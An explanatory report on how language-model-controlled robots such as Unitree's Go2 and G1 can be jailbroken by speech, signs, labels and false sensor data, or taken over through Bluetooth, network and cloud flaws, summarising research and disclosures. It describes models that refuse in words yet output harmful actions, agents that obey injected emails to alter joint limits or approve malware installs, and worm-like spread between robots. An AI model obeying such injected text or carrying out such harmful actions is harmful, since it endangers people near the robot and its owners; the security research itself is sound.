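# Robots with language-model interfaces on wireless networks: how they can be taken over, and what AI agents could do with them

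## How robots that take instructions from language models are built and connected

A robot with a language-model interface takes orders in ordinary speech or text. A large language model (LLM), the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, turns those orders into actions the robot can carry out. Most of these robots are also networked devices. Their owners set them up over Bluetooth, steer them from a phone and receive software updates from the maker over the internet, and none of this has to go through the language model. A person can therefore command the robot through the language model or through the services that manage it, but the model's safety training only affects commands that go through the model.

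Much of the security research concerns the Go2, a four-legged robot that the Chinese company Unitree Robotics put on sale in July 2023. It weighs about 15 kg, stands 40 cm high and, in the mid-range version, can move at 3.5 metres per second, a running pace, according to *Go2 Robot Dog* (2024), a guide from the distributor Weston Robot. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a security study of the Go2, describes four-legged robots patrolling industrial sites, assisting in education and serving as household companions, and notes that the Go2 is cheap enough for universities, start-ups and hobbyists to buy. According to *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), police forces have also deployed the Go2, it has appeared in active war zones, and people have fitted guns and flamethrowers to it.

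These accounts show where the robots are but give little information about how many there are. Humanoids were still rare in 2025, when *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) described even the most successful makers as running small numbers of them in controlled pilot projects. Even sales figures would be a poor guide to how many robots have language-model interfaces. For example, the Air, the basic version of the Go2, has no voice function, though it has the same Bluetooth, Wi-Fi and app control as the more expensive versions.

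### From microphone to motor

When the owner of a Unitree Go2 says "go to the door", a microphone picks up the sound and speech-recognition software turns it into text. Unitree's manual describes a recognition module inside the robot, but in the experiments reported in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, commands went through Unitree's iPhone app.

The text then travels over the internet to a language model in a data centre, which in 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The model received the owner's words along with a system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation begins. The Go2's system prompt described a character for the robot to play (it was to act "coquettishly") and listed 24 ready-made functions, including walking a given distance, lying down, taking a picture and answering a question about what the camera sees.

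The model outputs a plan as a few lines of code that call the listed functions, and the Go2 runs the code. For "go to the door", the plan might be to take a picture, look for a door in it, walk two metres and look again. Conversation can make the robot do anything these functions allow, alone or in combination, but nothing else.

A more recent set-up on Unitree's humanoid, the G1, has the same structure. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a speakerphone captured the voice, OpenAI's Whisper software transcribed it, and the text went to one of three commercial models in the cloud or to a smaller model on a single consumer graphics card. All four models received the same system prompt and list of tools, which software translated into each provider's format, so the language model in such a robot can be replaced with another.

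The model is often surrounded by more software than this. In *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026) analyse a design coordinated by a nearby server. One program on the server combines the owner's order, a description of the scene and stored instructions into the text given to the model. Another matches the model's plan to the robot's available skills and sends commands to the robot by radio. The server also stores the system prompt and the safety rules as data. They found that nothing in this design independently checks what an order means before the motors carry it out.

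Motors can't directly execute an instruction like "Walk two metres". The Go2 has twelve joint motors, and staying upright requires continuously adjusting them to counter gravity and the force of the ground. A pretrained controller, which is software trained in advance, does this by turning simple commands into coordinated joint movements. Most of these commands specify how fast the robot should move forward, move sideways or turn.

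A language model is too slow to control a legged robot's joints itself. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate needed for real-time control at roughly 83 commands a second, and the rate current models manage, even without pausing to reason, at 0.2 to 0.4. The model therefore picks a direction and a speed, the controller moves the legs, and the camera sends back a new picture, which the model can use to correct the robot's course.

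This arrangement matters for security because the controller handles walking and needs only a velocity as input. A joystick, a phone or a program on a laptop can supply that as well as a language model can.

### The control plane

A robot's control plane is the set of services that its owner or maker uses to set up, configure, update and command it. The control plane is large; Mayoral-Vilches mapped 22 background services on the G1, two of which handle speech and chat. Every service that accepts outside input or gives out data is part of the robot's attack surface, and researchers have found serious flaws in several of these services.

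A new Go2 robot has no Wi-Fi password, so the phone app finds it over Bluetooth and carries out provisioning, the first-time setup. Huang and colleagues reconstructed the sequence. The app and the robot exchange a greeting, the app asks for the software version and serial number, and then it sends a country code and the name and password of the home network. The robot tries to join the network and reports the result. Provisioning determines which network the robot joins and gives the app the serial number it needs to register an owner, but none of the steps makes the robot move.

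After setup, the app communicates with the robot through WebRTC, which is common in browser video calls. The robot sends video and sensor readings to the phone and receives motion commands as short pieces of structured text. Unitree advertises remote driving with a live camera view, preset dances and jumps, mapping, autonomous patrols, drag-and-drop programming and control of an attached robotic arm. Anyone who controls the app's link can operate the robot as if holding its remote control and can see through its camera.

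Developers use a lower layer, the local message bus. ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, is an open-source framework that divides a robot's software into many small programs that exchange messages. The standard for carrying these messages is DDS, the Data Distribution Service. A program publishes messages under a topic, such as joint positions, and every program that subscribes to the topic receives them.

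Commands sent over the bus can give more control of the robot than the app does. Sample programs in *unitree ros2*, Unitree's public code collection, include both high-level motions and direct joint control for the Go2. For the G1, Unitree's *High-level motion service interface* describes whole-body control as basically equivalent to using the remote. Joint control allows more than that, and MYBOTSHOP's *GO2 User Manual* warns that it bypasses the balancing safeguards entirely, so an unsupported robot can fall over or damage itself.

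Access to the bus varies by robot. The *Unitree GO2 Pro Embodied AI Stack Survey* (2026) reports that the Go2's bus runs over its Ethernet cable, while Wi-Fi control uses WebRTC. On some mobile industrial robots from the Danish maker MiR, a poor default configuration of ROS exposed internal messages on every network interface, wired and wireless, according to GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020), an entry in the public catalogue of known security flaws.

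Some robots, or the add-on computers that run their language-model software, also have a settings page that the owner can open in a browser to choose a voice, switch models or, in some cases, edit the system prompt. The system prompt contains the model's rules and its list of functions, so anyone who can edit it can change how the robot responds to every later order, including the owner's.

Unitree's cloud records who owns each Go2 and connects phone and robot when they are far apart. After provisioning, the Go2's app sends the serial number and the user's account details to Unitree's server, which registers that user as the owner if it has none on file. A phone can connect at close range by joining the robot's hotspot or sharing a Wi-Fi network with it. When phone and robot are on different networks, the traffic goes through a server, so the connection works at any distance. This service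 costs money, and Weston Robot explains that each new Go2 comes with 120 yuan of credit for data transfer and GPT chat. When the credit runs out, the robot accepts connections only through its own hotspot.

The cloud also delivers software updates, which have more authority than anything else in the control plane because they can replace the programs that every other path depends on, including the walking controller. On the G1, Mayoral-Vilches observed that the update service and the status-reporting service kept persistent connections to outside servers, so this channel is open while the robot is running.

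### Four levels of reach

How dangerous a flaw is depends partly on how close an attacker must get to use it. Severity is usually measured with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by FIRST, a US non-profit organisation for security response teams. The National Vulnerability Database, a US government register, uses CVSS to score flaws. The attack vector, the part of the score that covers how close the attacker must be, has four levels, which OpenSSF's *Adjacent Attacker* (2024) and Google Cloud both define. The robot examples below all come from the 2025 study of the Go2 by Huang and colleagues.

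| Level | What the attacker needs | Example on the Go2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | To touch or handle the device | Copying or replacing the robot's software through a USB port |
| Local | A way to read, write or run things on the device itself, or a user who can be tricked into helping | A malicious app on the owner's phone that passes orders to the robot through Unitree's app |
| Adjacent | A place on the same local network, or within radio range | Posing as the owner's app over Bluetooth |
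| Network | Any connection, up to and including the whole internet | Claiming an unregistered robot through the maker's cloud |

Choosing between CVSS's attack categories takes some judgement. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Zephyr Project as of 03/04/2025* (2025) shows that the project rated a flaw in Zephyr, an operating system for small devices, as physical, while the database's analysts rated it adjacent, their standard choice for a flaw that an attacker can exploit only over Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or a local network. "Local" covers even a person who works on the machine through a remote terminal, according to the CVSS 4.0 text that Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0* reproduces.

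Speech fits none of the levels well, because a person who calls out an order from across the room neither touches the robot nor joins its network. Security researchers call an attacker at the adjacent level network-adjacent. Nagaraja and colleagues define this attacker by the ability to observe, insert or alter traffic on the links between a system's parts. An infected laptop on the robot's Wi-Fi network can do this for someone in another country.

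### Why such robots suit an AI agent

An AI agent can also operate these robots. An agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by using tools. It reads text, writes a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. The robots described here are easier for an agent to operate than one controlled only by a joystick, because they accept text at almost every layer.

The University of Southampton's *ros control*, a page of laboratory notes, shows that a single typed line containing the name of an action can make a Go2 sit or jump. Lenovo's *High-Level Motion Service Interfaces* lists functions that a Python or C++ program can call to set the speed and posture of the company's Daystar robot and to turn obstacle avoidance on or off. Makers wrote these interfaces for human programmers, but AI agents are also good at programming, and in Anthropic's Project Fetch, Claude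 models have already programmed a robot dog largely by themselves.

Isola (2026) argues in *Robot-Use Agents* that a general model in the cloud could use any internet-connected robot as a tool. Until now, giving a robot intelligence has meant fitting a purpose-built model to one type of machine, which is slow and deliberate work. A cloud model would need only a software update that exposes the robot's sensors and motor functions to the agent, with no new sensors, motors or processors. Isola presumes that users would have to give permission, and adds that the connection could also be vulnerable to hacking.

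Isola also concedes that agents respond slowly and may be less reliable than dedicated robot software. This limits fast or delicate movement but matters much less for the control plane, where a program can still change a setting, register an owner or tell the robot to walk to the door despite a delay of several seconds.

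## Jailbreaking a robot by speech, text and visible signs

A jailbreak is input that gets a language model to do something its safety training or instructions should make it refuse. Forbidden text is enough for someone jailbreaking a chatbot, but making a robot move also requires a plan that the robot can run. Many chatbot jailbreaks fail to produce a workable plan. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B and colleagues, 2026) explains that the resulting plans often contain logical errors or call functions the robot does not have.

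Researchers sort these attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the model's weights. A grey-box attacker knows part of it, such as which model does the planning and which functions it can call. A black-box attacker can only send input and watch what happens. These terms don't describe the attacker's location, so a black-box attacker could be standing beside the robot or typing from another country.

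### RoboPAIR

*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* presents RoboPAIR, the first algorithm designed to jailbreak robots run by language models. It adapts PAIR, an automated method for attacking chatbots. In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model responds, and a judge model scores the response from one to ten. The attacker model uses the score to improve the prompt. Against robots, PAIR tended to generate prompts for stories and explanations, and when it did obtain code, the code often called functions that did not exist.

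RoboPAIR gives the attacker model a list of the robot's functions and some examples of harmful actions. It adds a fourth model, which scores whether the robot could execute the code in the answer. The loop runs for up to ten rounds and stops early if both scores reach ten. The prompts it produces are ordinary sentences, usually with a fictional setting. An attacker could read them aloud to a robot that only takes speech, whereas some other chatbot attacks rely on strings of characters that are hard to read aloud.

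The researchers tried RoboPAIR on three systems, with seven harmful tasks for each and five attempts per task.

| Target | Attacker's knowledge | How the prompt arrived | Direct request | PAIR | RoboPAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, a self-driving model from NVIDIA | White-box | As text with a short video clip; no vehicle | 5 of 35 | 9 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with a GPT-4o planner | Grey-box | Through the planner's text interface | 1 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
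| Unitree Go2 | Black-box | Read aloud into Unitree's iPhone app | 3 of 35 | 17 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The Dolphins tasks included driving into pedestrians and off a bridge, but the model only wrote plans and no car moved. The Jackal and the Go2 were tested on the same list of tasks, which included blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching people and colliding with a person. On the Go2, an attempt counted as a success only if the robot physically carried out the action.

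Much simpler methods did almost as well as RoboPAIR. After the Go2 had refused a harmful request, repeating the request without the incriminating details worked in 34 of 35 attempts. Some of these successes were ordinary movements. Walking a metre and sitting down is harmful if the robot has a bomb on its back, but the order doesn't mention the bomb. RoboPAIR's perfect scores are therefore stronger evidence of weak refusals than of a clever algorithm, and *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* asks whether automated attacks are even needed.

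By reading function calls aloud, the researchers also got the Go2 to switch off its obstacle avoidance, after which it would collide with anything in its path.

The Go2 attack was black-box only in a loose sense, because the researchers first got the robot to recite its system prompt. They then used that prompt to run RoboPAIR offline against OpenAI's models, and needed the robot again only to deliver the finished prompts to it. They state that the Jackal and Go2 attacks require physical access to the robots, which makes misuse harder. However, the Go2 prompts went through the owner's app, which can also connect through Unitree's cloud. Someone who had taken over the owner's phone might therefore not need to be near the robot, though this is an inference from how the app works, and the experiments did not test it.

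### Speech, and refusals that don't stop the robot

In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) assumed an even weaker attacker, who could only talk to the robot as any user would. They wrote 277 malicious requests for physical acts and gave them to five models, each acting as the planner for a robot arm.

The first attacks used 100 existing jailbreak prompts written for chatbots, which made harmful requests less likely to succeed. GPT-4-turbo produced a harmful action for 25% of plain requests, but for only 1% to 14% when one of these prompts came first. The prompts told the model to become another character, and it then followed its role as a robot planner less closely. It might agree to the request in words without producing any action.

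Zhang and colleagues designed three attacks for robots. One, the contextual jailbreak, has the model play a role in which it is still a robot, and it succeeded with 83% of requests to GPT-4-turbo. Another, conceptual deception, describes a harmful act as a series of physical steps without naming the harm, and it succeeded with 65%.

The safety misalignment attack, which had a 66% success rate, exploits the format of the model's output. Robot planners often return a spoken reply and a list of actions in separate fields. Zhang and colleagues found that a model could refuse in the reply but still list the forbidden movement among the actions. The robot's software executes the list, so the refusal has no effect. An attacker can make this more likely by insisting on complete, structured output.

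GPT-4o was harder to manipulate than GPT-4-turbo. The three attacks succeeded on GPT-4o 45% to 54% of the time, compared with 24% for direct requests. Zhang and colleagues also tested two real robot arms that used GPT-4-turbo and took spoken orders through speech recognition. In sets of 35 trials, the attacks succeeded 68.57% of the time on average, compared with 22.85% for direct requests.

One of several proposed guardrails, which also include systems such as RoboGuard, compares the model's words with its actions. This helps only when the two disagree. On the open model LLaVA-1.5, the check cut the success rate of safety misalignment attacks from 36% to 21%. It cut the success rate of conceptual deception attacks only from 60% to 58%, because in those attacks the model's words match its actions.

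According to the ethics statement in *BadRobot*, a real attack would need physical access to the robot, carefully written prompts, a lack of basic safety monitoring and suitable surroundings, such as a weapon within the robot's reach.

### Newer models and more open-ended robots

The models in these experiments are now several generations old. Their successors are much better at controlling robots but have not improved as much at refusing harmful commands.

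Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, tested seven recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on five hazardous tasks, with little or no attempt to trick them. The tasks included stabbing a baby doll and putting a can of compressed air on a burner. When a user asked for instructions in text, the models refused 73% of the time. When a system prompt told them they controlled a robot and asked only for a plan, they refused 84% of the time. But when they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, they refused 18% to 25% of the time, depending on the interface.

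Six of the models then controlled a real robot in 864 trials. They refused 18% of the 612 trials in which they chose gripper positions and 41% of the 252 in which they set joint angles. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every text request, refused none of its trials on the real robot.

Some of this compliance came from failure to understand the scene. GPT-6 Sol never recognised the doll as a doll, and in the 174 real runs where a model complied with the burner task, the model never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire. Yet telling the simulated robot's model what the objects were did not raise the refusal rate. Each task had only one wording, and in four of the five the model had to infer the danger, so the figures don't separate failure to notice a hazard from compliance despite noticing it. Either way, an attacker who can get instructions to such a model may not need a jailbreak.

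The Go2's model could only use its list of functions, but a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and runs its own programs, can now control a robot arm without any training on the task. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) gave three GPT-6-generation models control of an arm through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tested them on 36 tasks in simulation. The models never refused or asked for confirmation, even when the user openly requested something harmful.

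Between 72% and 94% of runs ended in an unsafe outcome, depending on the model and how long it reasoned. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate when it reasoned least and the highest when it reasoned most. Sun and Zhang attribute this to more capable agents being more likely to finish a harmful task. Their overall figures include accidents, such as wiping a power strip with a wet cloth at a well-meaning user's request, so they do not measure misuse alone.

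Commercial robots are still vulnerable to spoken attacks. The Russian news report *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) describes a demonstration at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference in which talking to a Unitree Go2 robot dog led it to attack a person.

### Signs in the camera's view

An attacker can also influence a robot by changing what it sees. The Shawshank benchmark uses cues in the robot's surroundings instead of explicit malicious orders. Its attacks succeeded 2.5 times as often as BadRobot's, according to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of models that turn images and instructions into movement.

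In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used printed signs to attack a vehicle's model. This is a form of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. The attacker can't touch or hack the vehicle and doesn't know how its model works internally, but does know the model's task and system prompt and can test the same model in advance.

CHAI designs a sign in two stages. First, an attacker model proposes short phrases, software pastes them into sample images, and the target model's answers guide the next proposals. This produces a list of about ten phrases. A search program then tests combinations of phrases and colours, keeps the most successful and tries similar ones. Because the program scores each sign on many images, the attacker does not need to know exactly what the camera will see.

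Burbano and colleagues tested the signs on GPT-4o and on InternVL, a smaller open model. In simulation or on recorded images, a drone chose a rooftop for an emergency landing, another looked for a particular police car, and a self-driving car decided what to do at a crossing. They also printed signs and placed them in front of a small robotic vehicle, on or beside a second vehicle that blocked its path. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model chose what the attacker wanted.

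| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone landing | 0 | 72.8 | 15.5 | 66.4 |
| Police car search | 0 | 92.0 | 14.5 | 92.5 |
| Self-driving car | 6.2 | 81.8 | 29.4 | 54.7 |
| Real vehicle, sign on the other vehicle | 4.3 | 87.8 | 17.4 | 54.3 |
| Real vehicle, sign to the side | 4.3 | 92.5 | 17.4 | 42.1 |

InternVL often made the wrong choice even when no sign was present, so the attack's success rate overstates the signs' effect on it. GPT-4o rarely did, and Burbano and colleagues say it was more vulnerable because it reads text better. On new images not used to design the signs, the attack's results against GPT-4o hardly changed, while its success rate against InternVL in the police car search fell to 66.5%.

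Wording mattered more than appearance. In the landing test with GPT-4o, a badly worded sign in optimised colours succeeded 6% of the time, a well-worded sign in plain colours 26%, and a sign with both optimised 73%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked, so bystanders might not understand a sign that works on the model.

In the vehicle test, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk that moving forward could cause a collision, but then cited the sign as evidence that moving was safe. The attack worked by giving the model false information about the road ahead, rather than by getting it to carry out an action it had classed as harmful.

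### Labels, sounds and false sensor readings

In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) studied a simulated wheeled robot running ROS 2. The robot's model read text from object labels and chose which of two zones to drive to. The attacker added text directing the robot to the other zone, either as a plain order to ignore earlier instructions or in one of two formats that imitate the hidden markings around a model's instructions. Dorzhiev ran each version 100 times on each of five models.

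Llama-3.3-70B and the much smaller Gemma-3n followed the attacker's orders every time. Llama-3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B never followed the plain order but always followed the two disguised ones. DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the three versions in 99%, 93% and 61% of runs. The version with the 61% rate had scored 100% when tested with only five runs. RoboPAIR's perfect scores also came from five attempts per task, so they may also be imprecise.

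These figures measure whether the model can tell its owner's orders from text it happens to read. They are not comparable with BadRobot's. Driving to the wrong zone is not obviously harmful, so a model's safety training would not lead it to refuse.

Each spoken version of the attack worked on DeepSeek in at least 29 of 30 runs, even when speech recognition garbled the disguised order. Dorzhiev transcribed one synthetic recording of each version and reused the text, so this tested the model's response, not how well the attack would work in a noisy room. A filter on incoming text blocked all the known attack patterns, but 58 of 570 attempts with reworded or disguised orders got through.

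Dorzhiev also attacked the robot's LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. One of the robot's programs turns these distances into a written description of nearby obstacles and puts it in the model's system prompt. By publishing false distances on the robot's message bus, an attacker could make the robot turn or stop for obstacles that were not there. This worked in all 90 runs, again with DeepSeek. The attack did not have to overcome a refusal, because a model has no reason to refuse to stop for an apparent obstacle.

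The attacker in this case needs access to the robot's network or software but doesn't need to be near the robot. Dorzhiev points out that the same access would let them send speed commands without going through the model. False readings are harder to detect than direct commands, since the robot's logs show it responding sensibly to an obstacle. Authentication on the message bus would stop outsiders from sending either kind of message.

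### Distance, refusals and numbers of robots

All of these attacks need a way to send input to the model, and in most of the experiments the input was delivered near the robot. In BadRobot, the attacker speaks to the robot, and in CHAI, the attacker puts a sign where the robot's camera will see it. These are physical-access jailbreaks, meaning the attacker must come within earshot, sight or reach of the robot.

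A robot whose model also reads email does not have this protection. In Sun and Zhang's simulated tests, an outsider planted instructions in emails, in forged software updates or in the output of the robot's driver, the program that connects the arm to the computer. The user's own request was always harmless. The attacks succeeded in nine or ten out of eleven cases (82% to 91%) for every model and setting.

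One of these emails led the agent to reduce a joint's permitted rotation from 320 degrees to 40. The new limit was saved in the robot's settings and would have restricted the arm in every later session. Another email got the robot to press Enter on a computer keyboard while an installation prompt for malicious software was open. The key press bypassed the confirmation that the agent's own software would have required.

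Attackers can sometimes avoid triggering a refusal. A false LiDAR reading contains no request for the model to refuse, and a misleading sign can make a dangerous movement look safe. Replacing the system prompt can also prevent a refusal.

Most of the experiments targeted one robot at a time, and a spoken jailbreak reaches only robots that can hear it. A sign could affect any passing vehicle with a similar model, and a malicious software driver could reach everyone who installs it. An attack could also spread between robots that plan together. *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (2026) concerns the spread of unsafe actions from one compromised robot to the rest of its team.

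## Taking over a robot through Bluetooth, the local network or the maker's cloud

An attacker who breaks into a robot's control plane doesn't need to jailbreak its language model, because the model never receives a request it could refuse. Researchers have taken over robots through the Bluetooth setup channel, the operator's local network and the maker's cloud servers. Most of the flaws they used are long-known kinds of security mistake, in which a robot or server acts on a message without checking who sent it or what it contains.

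### UniPwn and the Bluetooth setup channel

Unitree's robots receive the name and password of a Wi-Fi network from the owner's phone over Bluetooth. On 20 September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, an attack that uses this exchange to gain root access, or full administrative control of the robot's computer. It works on the four-legged Go2 and B2 and on the G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes it as the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

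The robot encrypts its setup messages, but Unitree had written the encryption keys into the robots' software, and Makris had published them that July. A phone needed only those keys to log in, so anyone could now do it.

The robot also did not check what the messages contained. It passed the Wi-Fi name and password to a system script that had root access. If an attacker had put a command in either field, the script would run it with the same access. This type of flaw is known as command injection.

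The same mistake affected four models because they share software. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the official record of the flaw, all Unitree models use firmware (the software built into a device) derived from a single codebase, MIT Cheetah.

The demonstration that Makris and Finisterre published only restarts the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could do much more, such as hiding a program in the startup routine that sends out data and blocks new firmware without the owner's knowledge. Such a robot would be difficult to repair because it would no longer accept the update that fixes the flaw. Makris was also worried because police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2. He said the researchers had tried to warn the force before going public but got no answer.

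It is hard to tell whether Unitree has fixed UniPwn. The researchers first contacted the company in May 2025, and it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out "in the near future".

Later evidence conflicts on whether Unitree fixed the weakness. MITRE lists Go2 firmware up to version 1.1.8 and G1 firmware up to 1.4.4 as affected and treats later versions as unaffected, but does not say what Unitree changed in them. A year after the disclosure, *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (Humanoid.guide, 2026) relayed a Tech Times report that independent researchers had documented no public patch and that the weak login design was still in production firmware. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) covers an investigation by Benn Jordan that included running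 commands on a Unitree robot dog through the Wi-Fi password, so the weakness still existed on at least one robot, though not necessarily in the newest firmware.

OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) describes a later command injection flaw in the Go2, affecting firmware versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4. It was published on 24 October 2026 with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. The score is based on an attacker being able to exploit the flaw over the internet without logging in, but only if a user does something that unintentionally helps. OffSeq had no reports of anyone exploiting it. Its table of affected products lists no fixed version, but AI-generated advice on the same page recommends upgrading to 1.1.11.5.

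Vacuums, lawnmowers and other robots made by the Chinese company Ecovacs have had similar problems. According to a US government notice in GCVE's database, an attacker within Bluetooth range, or with suitable network access, could in some cases take complete control of a robot, and some of the flaws expose cameras and microphones.

### The G1 flaws of August 2026

On 27 August 2026, after about three months of work, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to gain root access to a Unitree humanoid. They affect the G1 EDU, a separate model from the basic G1. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed whether other Unitree robots have the same flaws.

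The first, CVE-2026-76639, is a path traversal flaw in the service that runs the robot's chatbot. This service accepts uploads of "knowledge" for the chatbot, but it hardly checked the file names. A file name can include a path to a different folder, so an attacker could place a file almost anywhere on the robot's computer, including in a folder of scripts that another service would run with root access.

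*CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's national cyber security agency, INCIBE, lists two further weaknesses that the attack relied on. The software that passes messages from WebRTC, the app's control link, to the robot's internal message bus did not require a login, and any program on the robot could read a stored encryption key. An attacker therefore needed no password. *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* (Laskov, 2026) explains that the attacker did have to be nearby, because the way in is through an Ethernet cable or the robot's own Wi-Fi access point.

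The attacker uploads a program through the chatbot's software for the robot's computer to run. This doesn't involve the language model, so safety training could not have prevented the attack.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-76640, begins with Bluetooth, over which any nearby device could request a package containing the robot's secret key without pairing first. Unitree had encrypted the package so that only its cloud server could decrypt it, and the phone app sent it there when an owner connected. However, the server decrypted the package for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme's finding that this one key unlocked both the Bluetooth link and the signalling that sets up WebRTC connections.

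An attacker with the key could use the robot's Wi-Fi setup functions. The setup script copied the Wi-Fi password into a settings file without sanitising it, so the attacker could make the robot join a hotspot they controlled. The Bluetooth software also had a buffer overflow, meaning it accepted more data than it had reserved memory for, and the excess overwrote neighbouring memory. Laflamme used the overflow to run a command with root access.

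This was harder than the chatbot attack. Laflamme needed information from the first flaw to make the second work reliably, and VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the attack's complexity as high.

Both attacks give root access to the computer that controls the G1's movement. Laflamme, quoted by Paganini, writes that an attacker could watch and listen through the robot, make it speak, replace its onboard AI models, tamper with its perception and movement, or switch off collision detection. The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg), and Laflamme warns that it could do serious damage by running into a child or stepping on someone's foot. An attacker could also steal the robot by walking it out of the building.

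Unitree handled this disclosure much better than it handled UniPwn. In July 2026, about two months after Laflamme's report, it changed the cloud server to check that an account is linked to a robot before releasing the robot's key. Paganini reports that the company paid Laflamme $5,000 and that Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal. The check stops strangers from obtaining keys, but someone who already has a robot's key can still use it. The Hacker News reports that an owner could also still recover the key to their own robot.

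The flaws in the robot's own software needed a firmware update. When The Hacker News reported on them on 28 August, it found no guidance from Unitree naming a fixed version. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Laflamme, Unitree had released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. The update reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, but Laflamme had not checked this.

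HOL, which sells security software for AI agents, checked the public data on the Bluetooth flaw on 11 October and found no repaired version listed. The entry had last changed on 8 September, so it may be out of date. The cloud repair is well supported, but the evidence for the firmware repair is a second-hand report whose source had not tested the fix.

Qu, Xu and Xiao, like Laflamme, found several ways into Unitree's robots. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at a Chaos Computer Club event, they report exploiting flaws in the robots' Bluetooth, long-range radio, WebRTC and cloud services. They also used prompt injection to gain root access through the robot's AI agent. A jailbreak can therefore give an attacker control of the robot's whole computer, not just the movements the model is allowed to choose from.

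### Spread from robot to robot

Makris and Finisterre said UniPwn is wormable, meaning that an infected robot could scan for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over without human help. Each of those robots could then do the same. The range is about 30 metres, according to Humanoid.guide.

For UniPwn, the claim that one robot can infect another was inferred from how the flaw works. IEEE Spectrum describes no test of it. The US cyber security agency CISA classes the flaw as not automatable in an assessment attached to MITRE's record, but gives no reason. However, the infected robot has a Bluetooth radio and the keys are public, and nothing in the published description of the attack requires a person at each robot.

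Laflamme tested the spread of the 2026 attack with two G1 robots in one room. The experiment shows that one robot can attack another, but it can't show how quickly an infection would move through a warehouse or how often it would fail.

The two attacks also differ in how easily Unitree could stop an outbreak. In the 2026 attack, an infected robot had to get a separate key from Unitree's cloud for each new robot it attacked. Unitree could therefore stop the spread by changing its server, and Laflamme confirms that the July repair stops the attack as demonstrated. UniPwn doesn't use the cloud, so Unitree could only stop it by updating each robot, and an infected robot might block the update.

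TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that a worm's spread in practice would depend on how owners configure, patch and operate their robots. It would also depend on where the robots are. Universities, research institutions and individual developers bought 74% of the humanoids that Unitree sold in 2025, according to the Tech Times figures in Humanoid.guide. A laboratory may keep several robots within 30 metres of each other, but the next laboratory is usually much further away. A Bluetooth worm could cross that gap only if someone moved an infected robot, for example to a trade fair, or if the worm could also spread over a network.

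Bluetooth's short range also offers less protection than it seems to, because a distant attacker might be able to reach the robot through a compromised laptop near it.

### The local network

Many robots provide their own Wi-Fi network to communicate with their operator's tablet. One example is the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics and used by armed forces and security teams. Its operator uses the network to watch the cameras, steer the robot and manage its sensors.

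INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (27 July 2026) described three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app, all of which an attacker can exploit from the local network.

| Flaw | Missing check | What an attacker could do | Severity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12989 | No login for the web administration page or the interface that programs use | Watch live video, move the robot, manage its sensors, and send commands such as pause and emergency stop | 8.7 |
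| CVE-2026-12990 | No proper check on which apps join a session that is already running | Join unnoticed with a modified app, see the video and partly control the robot while the operator stays connected | 7.7 |
| CVE-2026-12991 | No cryptographic proof that messages are genuine and unaltered | Intercept and change messages, disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control | 8.7 |

CVE-2026-12991 has the most worrying physical consequences because an attacker can lock the operator out. If the attacker steers the robot towards someone, the operator is the person most likely to notice and stop it, but the app's emergency stop may not work because it depends on the same connection. The point about the emergency stop is an inference from the advisory, which does not say whether the Vision 60 can be stopped another way.

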